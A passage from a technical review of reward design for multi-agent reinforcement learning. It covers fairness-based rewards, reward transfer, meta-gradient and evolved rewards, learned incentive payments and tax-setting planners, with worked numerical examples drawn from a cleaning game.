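
Fairness can also enter through logarithms, which make an extra point worth more to an agent that has little. Xu and colleagues give each of two agents the reward log(own payoff) + α × log(other's payoff), where this α is the weight on the other agent. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if

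α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

The payoffs must be positive, so the designer has to add a constant to those of the cleaning game. Adding 2 gives R = 3, S = 1 and T = 4, and a threshold of about 0.26. Adding 10 raises the threshold to about 0.43. The designer must therefore choose the constant as well, although it has no effect under ordinary mixing. As with inequity aversion, reaching the threshold does not rule out the bad equilibrium, in which nobody cleans. With 2 added, that equilibrium remains stable until α exceeds 1.

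### The smallest transfer that removes the dilemma

The methods described so far change only the rewards that agents learn from, not their actual payoffs. An agent that cleans can receive a generous training reward and still collect no apples. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that such rewards are not drawn from any actual payoff, and that a self-interested party has no reason to adopt them for its own agent. They propose that agents commit in advance to giving others fixed shares of their actual payoffs.

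A commitment of this kind can benefit the agent that makes it. Suppose only A pledges 60% of its payoff to B. If B cleans, it loses 1 point and A gains 2, of which B receives 1.2. B gains 0.2 overall, so it cleans, and A keeps 0.8. Both do better than when nobody cleans.

If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, the game's self-interest level is the largest s that still resolves the dilemma. Below that level, cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the cleaning game, an agent that doesn't clean gains s × 1 and loses (1 − s) × 2, so the level is 2/3. This is the same as the mixing threshold, with w = 1 − s. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the level is 3/4.

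With more than two agents, directing transfers to particular agents can let each agent keep more of its payoff. Suppose three agents are in a circle, and each can give up 1 to give the next one 3. If each agent splits its transfer equally between the other two, it can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff before giving stops being in the agents' interest, because part of the transfer goes to an agent whose choice doesn't affect it. If each transfers only to the agent whose choice affects it, the limit rises to 3/4. The method needs a currency that all the agents value equally and some way to enforce the commitment, such as a legal contract.

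Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level for games too complex to solve on paper. They first trained agents on their own payoffs, then lowered s in stages until the group reached its best result. With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in their version of Harvest, where the total payoff rose from 295 to 540 as s fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In Cleanup, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. These estimates are coarse. In Cleanup, the group's result at 0.29 was significantly worse than its best at their chosen threshold of 0.1, but not at the more usual 0.05.

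In Cleanup, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, but it received a share of every apple the others picked, which would be an eighth at s = 0.25. In both games, training at the self-interest level also gave better results than a full team reward, perhaps because each agent could still detect some effect of its own actions.

A third game, about picking mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, although its design appeared to reward selfishness. The mushrooms that benefited everyone also spread when agents ate them, so eating them served each agent's own interest in the long run. Reward exchange made the results slightly worse. A designer who assumed a conflict and set a weight to correct it would have been addressing a problem that didn't exist.

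### Unequal agents

Comparing payoffs makes sense when agents have equal opportunities. Suppose that B has a fixed 5-point disadvantage in the cleaning game, so it is always behind A. Cleaning still costs B 1 point and now also widens the gap by 3, so no value of α can make B clean. If β exceeds 1/3, A cleans alone.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. The low earners stopped moving under inequity aversion. Under social value orientation with equality as the target, they used their beams to remove high earners from play, which narrowed the earnings gap.

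Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's running total of rewards by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, then compare the results. An agent then counts as ahead only if its total is high within its own past range. The rescaling also fixes a fault in the angle formula when rewards can be negative. Without it, if one agent earns 1 and the other −1, both have an angle of −45°, though only one gained. In Harvest, the revised rewards brought higher returns and removed the targeted attacks. They also let the designer hold more powerful agents to a stricter standard, which adds another weight to set by hand.

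### Tuning and exploitation

The main practical objection to all these rewards is that their weights do not carry over between games. McKee and colleagues' best weight in Harvest was twice their best in Cleanup, and Mohamed and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each game and group size. Algorithms may need separate testing too. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is a benchmark built to show how the ranking of algorithms changes with the balance between cooperation and competition.

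Designers can measure the self-interest level instead of guessing it, but this takes a lot of training. Willis and colleagues trained for 18 million steps at each stage, with five runs. Designers can also use evolutionary search to set rewards. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) evolved rules for rewarding and punishing other agents. Groups using these rules outperformed groups of purely selfish or altruistic learners.

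*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) tested one reward across games ranging from fully competitive to fully cooperative, with agents unsure which game they were playing. Each agent's reward mixed its actual payoff with the payoff it would have received against a copy of itself. In the cleaning game, the copy would clean whenever the agent did, so cleaning becomes the better choice once the imagined payoff has more than half the weight. Where cooperating would make both players worse off, the imagined payoff favours not cooperating. This reward increased cooperation in the cooperative and mixed games, though each game involved two agents making a single choice each.

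Exploitation is harder to prevent by tuning. An agent with w = 0.4 cleans even if its partner learns only from its own payoff, so the agent gets −1 while the partner gets 2. An inequity-averse agent would stop cleaning, which protects it but leaves both with 0. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that the penalty for being ahead worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it, and they describe agents with this penalty as quite exploitable.

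A designer who controls every agent and never lets them meet outsiders need not worry about these problems. Otherwise, an agent should cooperate with like-minded partners and resist the rest, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. A fixed weight treats both kinds of partner alike. Fines can deter free riders where the game allows them, though with the drawback seen in Harvest, and binding transfers change a free rider's incentives if it agrees to them. Letting agents learn when to reward one another is more flexible.

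## Learning reward functions from the team's performance

Someone has to tune the weights of a hand-set reward again for each new game. An algorithm can do this instead by training agents on a reward, measuring how well they perform, and then adjusting the reward. The same approach can find intermediate rewards for a task with sparse rewards, or a separate reward for each member of a team.

### The best reward for a limited learner

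If a learner had unlimited data, memory and computing time, no training reward could do better than the task metric. Real learners have limits, and a different reward can partly make up for them. Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated the optimal reward problem from this observation in 2009. The aim, as Zheng, Oh and Singh explain in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), is to find the reward that leads a particular learner, in a particular environment, to the best result on the task metric.

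A different reward helps in the three-action game. Its agents settle on 4 points instead of 10 because the first action does badly while the partner is still choosing at random. If the designer adds 5 points for choosing that action, its average against a random partner rises from −3.33 to 1.67, above the third action's 1.33, and both agents learn to prefer it. They then earn the full 10 points on the task metric. Agents that could work out the whole game in advance would not need the extra 5 points.

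Finding such a reward takes two loops. In the inner loop, the agents learn from the current reward. In the outer loop, an algorithm adjusts the reward to raise the outer objective. If η stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward and θ(η) for the policies that agents learn from it, the problem is to

maximise J(θ(η)) over η

where J is the outer objective. Singh and colleagues tried every reward in a small set, which is impractical for larger ones. Sorg and colleagues replaced this search with gradient steps in 2010, but only for agents that plan by searching ahead with a model of the environment. When the agents are themselves learning, the reward affects their behaviour only by changing what they learn, so the gradient has to pass through the learning step.

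### One update in the cleaning game

Suppose the designer of the cleaning game adds a bonus of η points for cleaning to each agent's training reward and lets an algorithm choose η. The outer objective is the team's total payoff, excluding the bonus.

Each agent cleans with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its policy's only parameter. Cleaning changes the agent's own training reward by η − 1, whatever its partner does. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so a policy step of size 1 gives

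θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)(η − 1)

Both agents start with θ = 0 and η = 0, so p = 0.5. The step lowers θ to −0.25 and the cleaning probability to 0.438.

The algorithm then works out how a slightly larger bonus would have changed the result of that step. Each agent that cleans adds 1 to the team's total, so the expected total is 2p′, where p′ is the new probability. By the chain rule,

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη = 2p′(1 − p′) × p(1 − p) = 0.492 × 0.25 = 0.123

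This derivative is the meta-gradient. The first factor is how much the team would gain from a small increase in both agents' θ′, and the second is how much the bonus affects θ′. A reward step of size 10 sets η to 1.23. Since the bonus now exceeds the net loss of 1, the next policy step raises the cleaning probability to 0.452. Another reward step raises η to 2.45, and another policy step raises the probability to 0.541.

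This calculation used exact probabilities, but in practice the algorithm must estimate them from play. If it estimates the first factor from a single round, the meta-gradient is 0 when neither agent cleans, 0.03 when one does and 0.56 when both do. The average is still 0.123, but a reward step based on one round would be erratic. Averaging over 100 rounds would reduce the standard deviation from about 0.21 to 0.02.

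The meta-gradient also depends on how often the agents already clean. If they start by cleaning 1% of the time, the meta-gradient is about 0.0002, more than 600 times smaller. With the same step sizes, the agents stop cleaning before the bonus grows large enough, and η levels off near 0.23, well below the cost. They would have to start at roughly 2.5% for the bonus to grow large enough in time. A learned bonus can strengthen behaviour that the agents already try, but it may not restore behaviour that they have almost stopped trying.

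### From one policy step to a whole lifetime

Zheng and colleagues made this kind of update practical for neural networks. In their method, LIRPG, one network holds the policy and another produces an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1 for each action. The policy learns from the task reward plus a small multiple of the intrinsic reward, while the reward network learns from the task reward alone. Each update to the reward network should use a fresh episode played with the updated policy. To save time, LIRPG reuses the previous episode and reweights its actions by how much more or less likely they are under the updated policy.

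Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on single agents. Agents with the learned reward beat agents trained on the game score alone in all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. However, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward on each game and showed the best, while the other agents kept their standard settings, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. A second experiment used the same settings for five simulated robots, whose task reward arrived only every 20 steps. The learned reward clearly helped four of them, but the four-legged Ant did worse with it. In three of the five tasks, agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as those that also received the task reward.

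LIRPG accounts for a reward's effect on only the next policy update, although a reward can affect everything an agent learns later. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead maximised the lifetime return, the total task reward an agent collects over its training. Each lifetime began with a new, untrained agent and a new version of the task, and only the reward network carried over. This network had a memory of the agent's lifetime so far, so it could reward exploration early and stop later.

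One task was a small room with three objects. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B at most 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stayed fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. The learned reward led new agents to visit A and C in the first two episodes and then keep visiting whichever was better. An objective based on single episodes would discourage a first visit to A that turned out badly, even though the agent needed the information. The lifetime objective gave better results than the episodic one in three of the four tasks.

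In another task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current choice, which made its policy more random and helped it adapt. Partners that keep learning also change an agent's environment, though seldom on such a regular schedule.

A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, so following the gradient through all of them would be infeasible. Zheng and colleagues cut the gradient off after five updates and trained another network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime. They still ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times, which comes to about 64 million policy updates for each small grid world.

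In tests without teammates, the learned reward could be reused to train new agents. It still helped when the researchers reversed the agents' movements, gave them diagonal moves or switched them to Q-learning. RL², a method that transfers a policy instead of a reward, did better in the original setting but poorly with reversed movements. The learned reward depended on where an agent ended up, so it remained useful when the agent had to take different actions to get there.

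### A separate reward for each teammate

The chain rule can also produce a different reward for each agent. LIIR, which Du, Han and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses

training rewardᵢ = team reward + λ × learned rewardᵢ

Each agent improves its policy using its own training reward, and LIIR adjusts all the learned rewards to raise the team's return. In the kitchen, a cook's learned reward for loading an onion should rise if loading it leads to more deliveries. LIIR therefore assigns credit without a hand-written rule for each agent's contribution.

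Individual rewards can also magnify early differences between agents. Suppose each agent in the cleaning game has its own bonus, and at first agent A cleans half the time and agent B a tenth of the time. The first meta-gradient is 0.062 for A's bonus and 0.008 for B's. A's bonus grows about eight times as fast, so A is likely to end up doing most of the cleaning. The team total is the same whichever agent cleans, so a designer who cares about the division of work would need a different outer objective.

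A designer who already has some intermediate rewards can have the algorithm learn only their weights. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu and colleagues (2020) use

training reward = task reward + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where f is the supplied shaping reward and z is a learned weight that can vary with the state and action. If f pays 3 points for every dish, z could fall to zero when no soup needs one, which would remove the loop of picking up and putting down dishes. In tests on a pole-balancing task and simulated robots, their algorithms used helpful shaping rewards and learned to ignore harmful ones, or even to turn them into helpful ones. These were single-agent tests. Learning weights is also more limited than learning a whole reward, because no weight can create a reward where f is zero.

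### An extra agent that sets the rewards

*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) avoids the meta-gradient by making the reward designer another learning agent, called the Generator. The Generator observes the state and the team's joint action, then decides whether to add an extra reward and how large to make it. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward is the team's reward plus a bonus when the team tries unfamiliar joint actions, minus a penalty each time the Generator switches the extra rewards on.

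The extra rewards resemble shaping rewards from a potential. While they are switched on, the Generator chooses a number gₜ at each step and the team receives

F = gₜ − gₜ₋₁/γ

The discounted sum of these rewards is zero if g is zero at the start and end of each period in which they are on. Mguni and colleagues prove that the team's best joint policy then stays the same. Their implementation may not meet this condition exactly. The published pseudocode does not show g returning to zero, and the listed settings give a discount factor of 0.95 for the extra reward but apparently 0.99 for the agents.

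In one test, agents had to collect apples together and lost points if only some of them tried. The Generator learned to add rewards near an apple only when both agents were within two cells of it. In another test, two agents had to pass through a corridor wide enough for one. Agents that learned independently never scored above zero, but with the Generator's rewards they learned to take turns. When Mguni and colleagues switched the rewards on at random in this task, the team did worse than one trained with the standard algorithm MAPPO and no extra rewards.

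Mguni and colleagues also compared LIGS with several other methods on five difficult StarCraft maps. LIGS had the highest median win rate on all five, and on one map MAPPO needed over a million more steps to catch up. LIIR's win rate was negligible, although its designers had reported good results in other StarCraft battles. This is weak evidence that LIIR generally fails on hard maps, because Mguni and colleagues ran each method only three times and LIGS was their own.

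### Fitting a reward to rankings

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, turn a sparse reward into a dense one by comparing recordings of play. The method takes two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and checks which earned more of the original reward. It then trains a network to give the better stretch a higher total. If the network's totals for stretches A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that A is better is

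e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Totals of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, give a probability of 57%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the comparisons as closely as possible. The agents then learn from the network's step-by-step rewards instead of the original ones, and their new behaviour is used to make more comparisons.

Abboud and Gal prove that this replacement preserves the game's Nash equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward ranks every possible course of play exactly as the original does. The proof also requires the environment and the other agents' behaviour to be deterministic. If either is random, a matching ranking is not enough. Suppose three outcomes earn 0, 1 and 10 under the original reward and 0, 9 and 10 under the learned one. The ranking is the same, but an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes, worth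 5 under both rewards, beats the middle outcome only under the original. Since the network is also fitted to a sample of short stretches of play, the theorem is more a motivation for the design than a guarantee that the learned reward preserves the equilibria.

In Abboud and Gal's experiments, agents moved around a crowded grid and received a new destination whenever they reached the old one. A planner marked a path for each agent, and the agent earned 0.01 points for each step onto a marked cell. The researchers made this reward sparse by holding back the points and giving them out at intervals. The table shows the average total reward at the end of training for 16 agents that learned independently. The potential in the middle column was based on distance to the destination.

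| Steps between payments | No shaping | Hand-set potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when the agents received their points immediately, as one would expect, but a large one when payments were delayed.

The agents did poorly on the task metric, however. With 20 steps between payments, the 16 agents together reached about 0.002 destinations per step, or roughly one every two 256-step episodes. Many had learned to step on and off marked cells, which earned points half the time without getting them anywhere. The original reward already allowed this exploit, and the learned reward reinforced it. Because the agents behaved so narrowly, the network had little evidence about alternatives, and the reward it learned kept them from branching out.

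Stronger encouragement to explore raised the rate to 0.031, or about eight destinations per episode, although results varied widely between runs. On new maps, these agents also collided less often than those trained without ARMS. Abboud and Gal's tables give destination rates only for ARMS, so they do not show whether its higher reward led to more completed journeys than other methods achieved. The reward totals rose as intended, so the problem would have been easy to miss in them.

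### Evolving rewards in a population

An evolutionary method trains a population of agents with different rewards, copies the rewards that work well and makes small random changes to the copies. It doesn't need a derivative of the learning process. It scores each reward after a long period of learning, so the score can also reflect effects that a gradient through one policy step would miss.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used this approach to train agents for capture the flag in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the task metric is winning, which gives agents almost no guidance during a match. Each agent in a population of 30 therefore had its own weights for internal rewards, which it received for events such as picking up a flag or hitting an opponent.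 An evolutionary process adjusted these weights according to how often the agents won. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, although the rewards were only one part of a large system.

Teammates in capture the flag win or lose together, so a reward that helps an agent win also helps its team. This is not true in a social dilemma. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied evolved rewards in five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest. An agent's training reward was its own reward plus the output of a small network that took as input a decaying total of each agent's recent rewards. The network can represent something like inequity aversion, but evolution chose its weights. Wang and colleagues drew the players from a population of 50 agents and compared several ways of matching and selecting them.

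| Reward network | Matching | Selection of reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | Agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | None | Same as the first row |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Agent's own score | Very good in both games |
| Shared by all five players | Random | Group's total score | Very good in both games |

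The cleaning game explains the failure in the second row. Under random matching, an agent whose reward leads it to clean always scores 1 point less than it would by not cleaning. Selection on individual scores therefore removes that reward from the population, however useful it is to others. If cleaners usually meet other cleaners, the reward spreads, because each agent scores 1 in a pair of cleaners and 0 in a pair of non-cleaners. With mixed matching, cleaners score higher on average than non-cleaners if their chance of meeting a cleaner is more than 50 percentage points higher.

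Matching agents by cooperativeness requires a reliable way to measure it. Wang and colleagues used the time an agent had spent cleaning in Cleanup and how far its score fell below the group's average in Harvest. Someone has to devise such a measure for each new game, which brings back some of the hand design that evolution was supposed to remove.

The shared network avoids this problem. In each episode, five policies receive the same reward network. Evolution selects policies by their own scores, but it selects reward networks by the total score of the group. A network that makes agents exploit one another lowers that total, so it tends to disappear. The networks also have to work with many combinations of policies, because the pairings keep changing. Groups trained this way did about as well as those trained with the hand-set inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, without anyone having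 to choose the reward's weights. The agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which a real system may not be able to provide.

Rewards based on what the other agents expected to earn in future generally gave worse and less stable results than rewards based on what they had recently earned. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards based on expected earnings become useful only once the agents have learned to predict their earnings well. Any reward that changes while agents learn can cause a similar problem, because value estimates formed under the old reward become outdated. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by letting agents train for 4 million steps before evolution could change their rewards.

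Each reward network had only two hidden units and about 14 adjustable numbers, but what it had learned was still hard to interpret. In Cleanup, one unit had almost no effect on the output, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large effects in opposite directions, perhaps because agents also had to discourage overharvesting. Many of the remaining weights were arbitrary. These explanations are interpretations, and nobody tested them by changing the weights. The larger networks in LIRPG or ARMS would be much harder to interpret.

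### Training a model to propose rewards

Evolution changes rewards at random, so poor proposals do not improve how it makes the next change. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, also train the proposer. In their method, DERL, the proposer is a small language model that writes a formula combining a few supplied measurements. Each formula serves as the reward for a full training run, and the resulting agent's success rate on held-out tasks becomes the proposer's reward. Training then makes proposals that beat the others in their batch more likely. DERL does not differentiate through the agent's learning, because that would be impractical with a written formula and hours of training.

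The agents in these tests were also language models, and each worked alone. The tests in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, measured task success and scored the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of each attempt. The table gives success rates on types of chore the agents had not trained on.

| Training reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task success only | 29.7% |
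| Average of all four measurements | 30.5% |
| RLVMR, a hand-designed reward for each step | 56.3% |
| DERL, one formula throughout | 65.0% |
| DERL, a new formula for each stage of training | 76.4% |

The four measurements helped little when weighted equally but were valuable in the right combination. Changing the formula between stages helped even more in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. It raised success from 47.7% to 98.2% on familiar tasks, but only from 30.1% to 31.3% on unfamiliar ones.

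Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer mattered by giving three proposers the same number of trials on school mathematics problems. Over seven rounds, the average accuracy of agents trained on DERL's formulas rose from 75.1% to 78.3%. Formulas from an untrained copy of the proposer did not improve, and neither did those from GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given the previous round's scores. With the best formula from each method, final accuracy was 79.2% for DERL, 77.2% for GPT-4o and 76.5% for the untrained copy, compared with 75.8% for a reward based only on correct answers. Training the proposer helped, but DERL's total gain over this simplest reward was 3.4 percentage points.

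Searching for a single formula took 40 to 128 training runs, which the comparisons of final training budgets leave out. Halving the number of proposals per round did not reduce accuracy on the mathematics problems, so some of these runs may be unnecessary. The scores were also too noisy to separate good formulas from one another. In one round on ALFWorld, the proposer wrote the same formula three times, and the resulting agents scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Much of the early improvement came from the proposer no longer writing formulas that failed to run or penalised success.

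Even a short formula can be puzzling. One that scored well in ALFWorld was

task success + (early score × middle score)/2 − late score/3

which lowers the reward for good steps near the end of an attempt. The success rates do not explain why this should help, or whether it helps at all compared with leaving the last term out.

DERL would need more compute with several agents, because each proposed formula would require training the whole team. The scores would probably also be noisier, since two teams that learn from the same formula can settle into different equilibria. The designer might need several runs to tell whether a good score came from the formula or from chance.

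## Learning what to pay other agents

LIRPG, LIIR and DERL all set the rewards that agents train on, which only someone who controls the training can do. When agents belong to different owners, each owner is unlikely to let an outsider change its agents' objectives. Another agent or an outside planner can still pay those agents for particular behaviour. An algorithm can learn which behaviour to pay for and how much to pay, and these payments are called incentives.

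### What a payment has to cover

In the cleaning game, an agent that cleans loses 1 point net, and its cleaning is worth 2 points to the other agent. If A pays B p points for cleaning, B gains p − 1 and A gains 2 − p, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. A still has no reason to clean unless B makes it the same offer. Then both clean, the payments cancel and each ends up with 1 point. Unlike the fixed transfers that Willis and colleagues studied, these payments depend directly on what the recipient does.

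An outside planner gets none of the benefit from cleaning. To get both agents to clean, it has to pay each more than 1, or over 2 in total, while the agents' total payoff rises by only 2. If the planner counts every point it spends as a loss, it should pay nothing.

The planner can avoid this problem if it has the power to tax the agents. Suppose it charges each agent 1.2 points whatever the agent does, and pays 1.2 to each agent that cleans. Cleaning then brings a net gain of 0.2, so both agents clean, each ends up with 1 point and the planner breaks even.

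### How LIO learns a payment

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why the simplest design, making payment one of an agent's ordinary actions, tends to fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is evaluated by the rewards that follow it in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over many episodes.

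Their method, LIO, gives each agent a separate network called an incentive function. Its inputs are the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and its output is a payment to each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. With A as the payer and B as the recipient, learning repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and B receives its reward from the game plus A's payments.
2. B updates its policy to increase that sum.
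3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. A adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus α times what it paid in the first.

The last step uses a meta-gradient through B's update, with A's return as the outer objective. Suppose B cleans half the time and A currently gives B no reward. With a policy step of size 1, as in the earlier learned-bonus example, the derivative is again 0.123.

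The cost to A works against this. Because B cleans half the time, raising the payment slightly costs A half the increase, weighted by α. The payment therefore starts to grow only if α is below about 0.25. With a more realistic policy step of 0.001, α would have to be below about 0.00025. If α were 1, A would bear the full cost of its payments, but the payment would never start to grow. Yang and colleagues likewise found that results were sensitive to α. If it was too large, payments fell to zero before either agent could learn their effect, while an α of zero could lead to pointless payments.

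### Three games, and some less favourable tests

Yang and colleagues first tested LIO on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is the cleaning game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. They proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation, and agents that estimated their gradients from play came close to it. In both the proof and the experiment, giving a reward did not reduce the giver's own.

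In the second game, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which loses them 1 point each. The best total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, because two of the three must pull the lever. LIO groups came close to both totals over 20 runs. Independent learners ended with negative totals, and agents that treated giving rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only in some runs.

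The third game was Cleanup with two agents on small maps. One LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner reward. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents and came close to a single controller trained on the joint reward. The penalty for giving reward was tiny here too, with α at 0.0001. Late in training, the harvester also began rewarding a scripted test agent that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. Its real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the harvester no longer had examples from which to learn the difference between a hit and a miss.

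Other researchers have had less success with LIO. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), LIO performed poorly in all four social dilemmas tested, including Cleanup. *MEDIATE* (2024) cites an earlier study in which agents that exchanged fixed tokens did better than LIO on efficiency and equality. Both papers propose rival methods, so their comparisons may somewhat understate LIO's performance.

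A more specific weakness is that LIO depends on the scale of the payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO cooperated well in the original prisoner's dilemma but did worse when they rescaled the game's payoffs. If every payoff in the cleaning game were ten times as large, a useful payment would have to be between 10 and 20, but LIO's maximum payment in the prisoner's dilemma was 3.

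Altmann and colleagues' alternative, DRIVE, has no payment size to tune. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that number, and both agents use the difference to adjust their rewards. If A regularly leaves the cleaning to B, A reports 2 and B replies with −1 − 2 = −3. A's reward falls to −1 and B's rises to 2, so their payoffs swap. Cleaning is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, at any reward scale. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE changes the incentives this way, but not that learning will converge. DRIVE also needs honest reports, since A could escape the penalty by reporting −1.

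### A planner that pays everyone

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a central planner learn the incentive function. Their method, MetaGrad, trains the planner to maximize total welfare minus the cost of payments by differentiating through every agent's learning step. The agents can be ordinary selfish learners.

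In an Escape Room with five agents, two have to pull the lever. The other three earn 30 points in total, the two pullers lose 2 in total, and the planner has to give each puller just over 1 point, so the best possible score is about 26. MetaGrad reached this score, and also reached the best score of about 40 with ten agents. Incentives are clearly worthwhile here, unlike in the cleaning game, because giving out about 2 points brings in 28. A planner that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run had the same random seed as the search for its settings. MetaGrad also achieved high welfare in two-agent Cleanup, where agents under the ordinary planner stayed selfish.

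### The AI Economist's learned taxes

A planner can also change agents' incentives through taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated an economy in which four or ten agents with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses to earn coins. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner set a tax rate for each income bracket. The simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents, so the planner needed no budget of its own. The planner's objective was either a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on the poor, or equality multiplied by productivity.

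The planner and the agents all used ordinary reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable because each tax change alters what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually. They also kept early tax rates highly random, so that agents learned to respond to many rates before the planner began to optimise the taxes.

In a simple economy where each agent made one decision, the learned taxes closely matched those from Saez's formula, a standard result in tax theory. In the larger simulation with four agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. But in the simulation, a higher rate on top incomes led the best builder to buy less material,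 which reduced the incomes of the agents who sold it.

High earners also learned to move income between tax years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The learned taxes still gave the highest welfare. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that a learned policy could also be effective in experiments with human participants. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless said their results were not ready to be used as real-world policy.

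Yang and colleagues, who developed MetaGrad, rebuilt the AI Economist on a smaller map with shorter episodes. Their version failed to beat a fixed schedule based on US federal income tax, even with gradual training. MetaGrad beat both the schedule and the rebuilt system without gradual training. This is only weak evidence against the original system, because the researchers reconstructed its main parts from published information and ran each method four times.

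In one run, MetaGrad quickly raised its score by taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes became almost equal. Productivity then collapsed as the agents learned that earning more was no longer worthwhile, and recovered only after the planner changed the taxes. Redistribution raises equality immediately, but output falls only after the agents learn more, so a gradient through one learning step can easily miss the damage.

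*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on how welfare is measured and on which responses the simulation allows. For example, the simulated agents could not emigrate or hide their income.

### Leaders, followers and ties

In all these planner problems, one party sets a payment rule and the others respond to it. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader chooses payments x to

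maximise F(x, π*(x)) − w × cost(x)

where F is the leader's return, π*(x) is the followers' best response to x and w is the weight on the cost of paying.

This problem is well defined only if π*(x) is a single response. In the cleaning game, a payment of exactly 1 leaves B indifferent about cleaning. If B cleans when indifferent, 1 is the best payment. If B doesn't, A must pay more than 1, and no best payment exists because A could always offer slightly less and still be above 1.

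This problem is more serious with several followers. Suppose a planner pays each agent 1.5 points, but only if both clean. If B cleans, A gets 2.5 for cleaning and 2 for not cleaning. If B does not clean, A gets −1 for cleaning and 0 for not cleaning. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both agents clean and one where neither does. In the first, the agents' payoffs before payments total 2 and the planner pays 3, while in the second both amounts are 0. The formula does not determine which equilibrium the planner should expect.

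A common remedy is entropy regularisation, which gives followers a small bonus for acting randomly. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) uses it to give each follower a unique best response that changes smoothly with the payment. With a bonus weight of 0.1, B would clean half the time for a payment of 1 and 73% of the time for 1.1. However, followers who affect one another can still have multiple equilibria. If the planner pays only when both agents clean, the same bonus leaves one equilibrium in which they almost never clean and another in which each cleans about 99% of the time.

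### What the convergence proofs cover

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, turn the two-level problem into a single one. Their algorithm adjusts the payments and the follower's policy together, and subtracts a penalty from the leader's objective:

λ × (the follower's best possible return − its current return)

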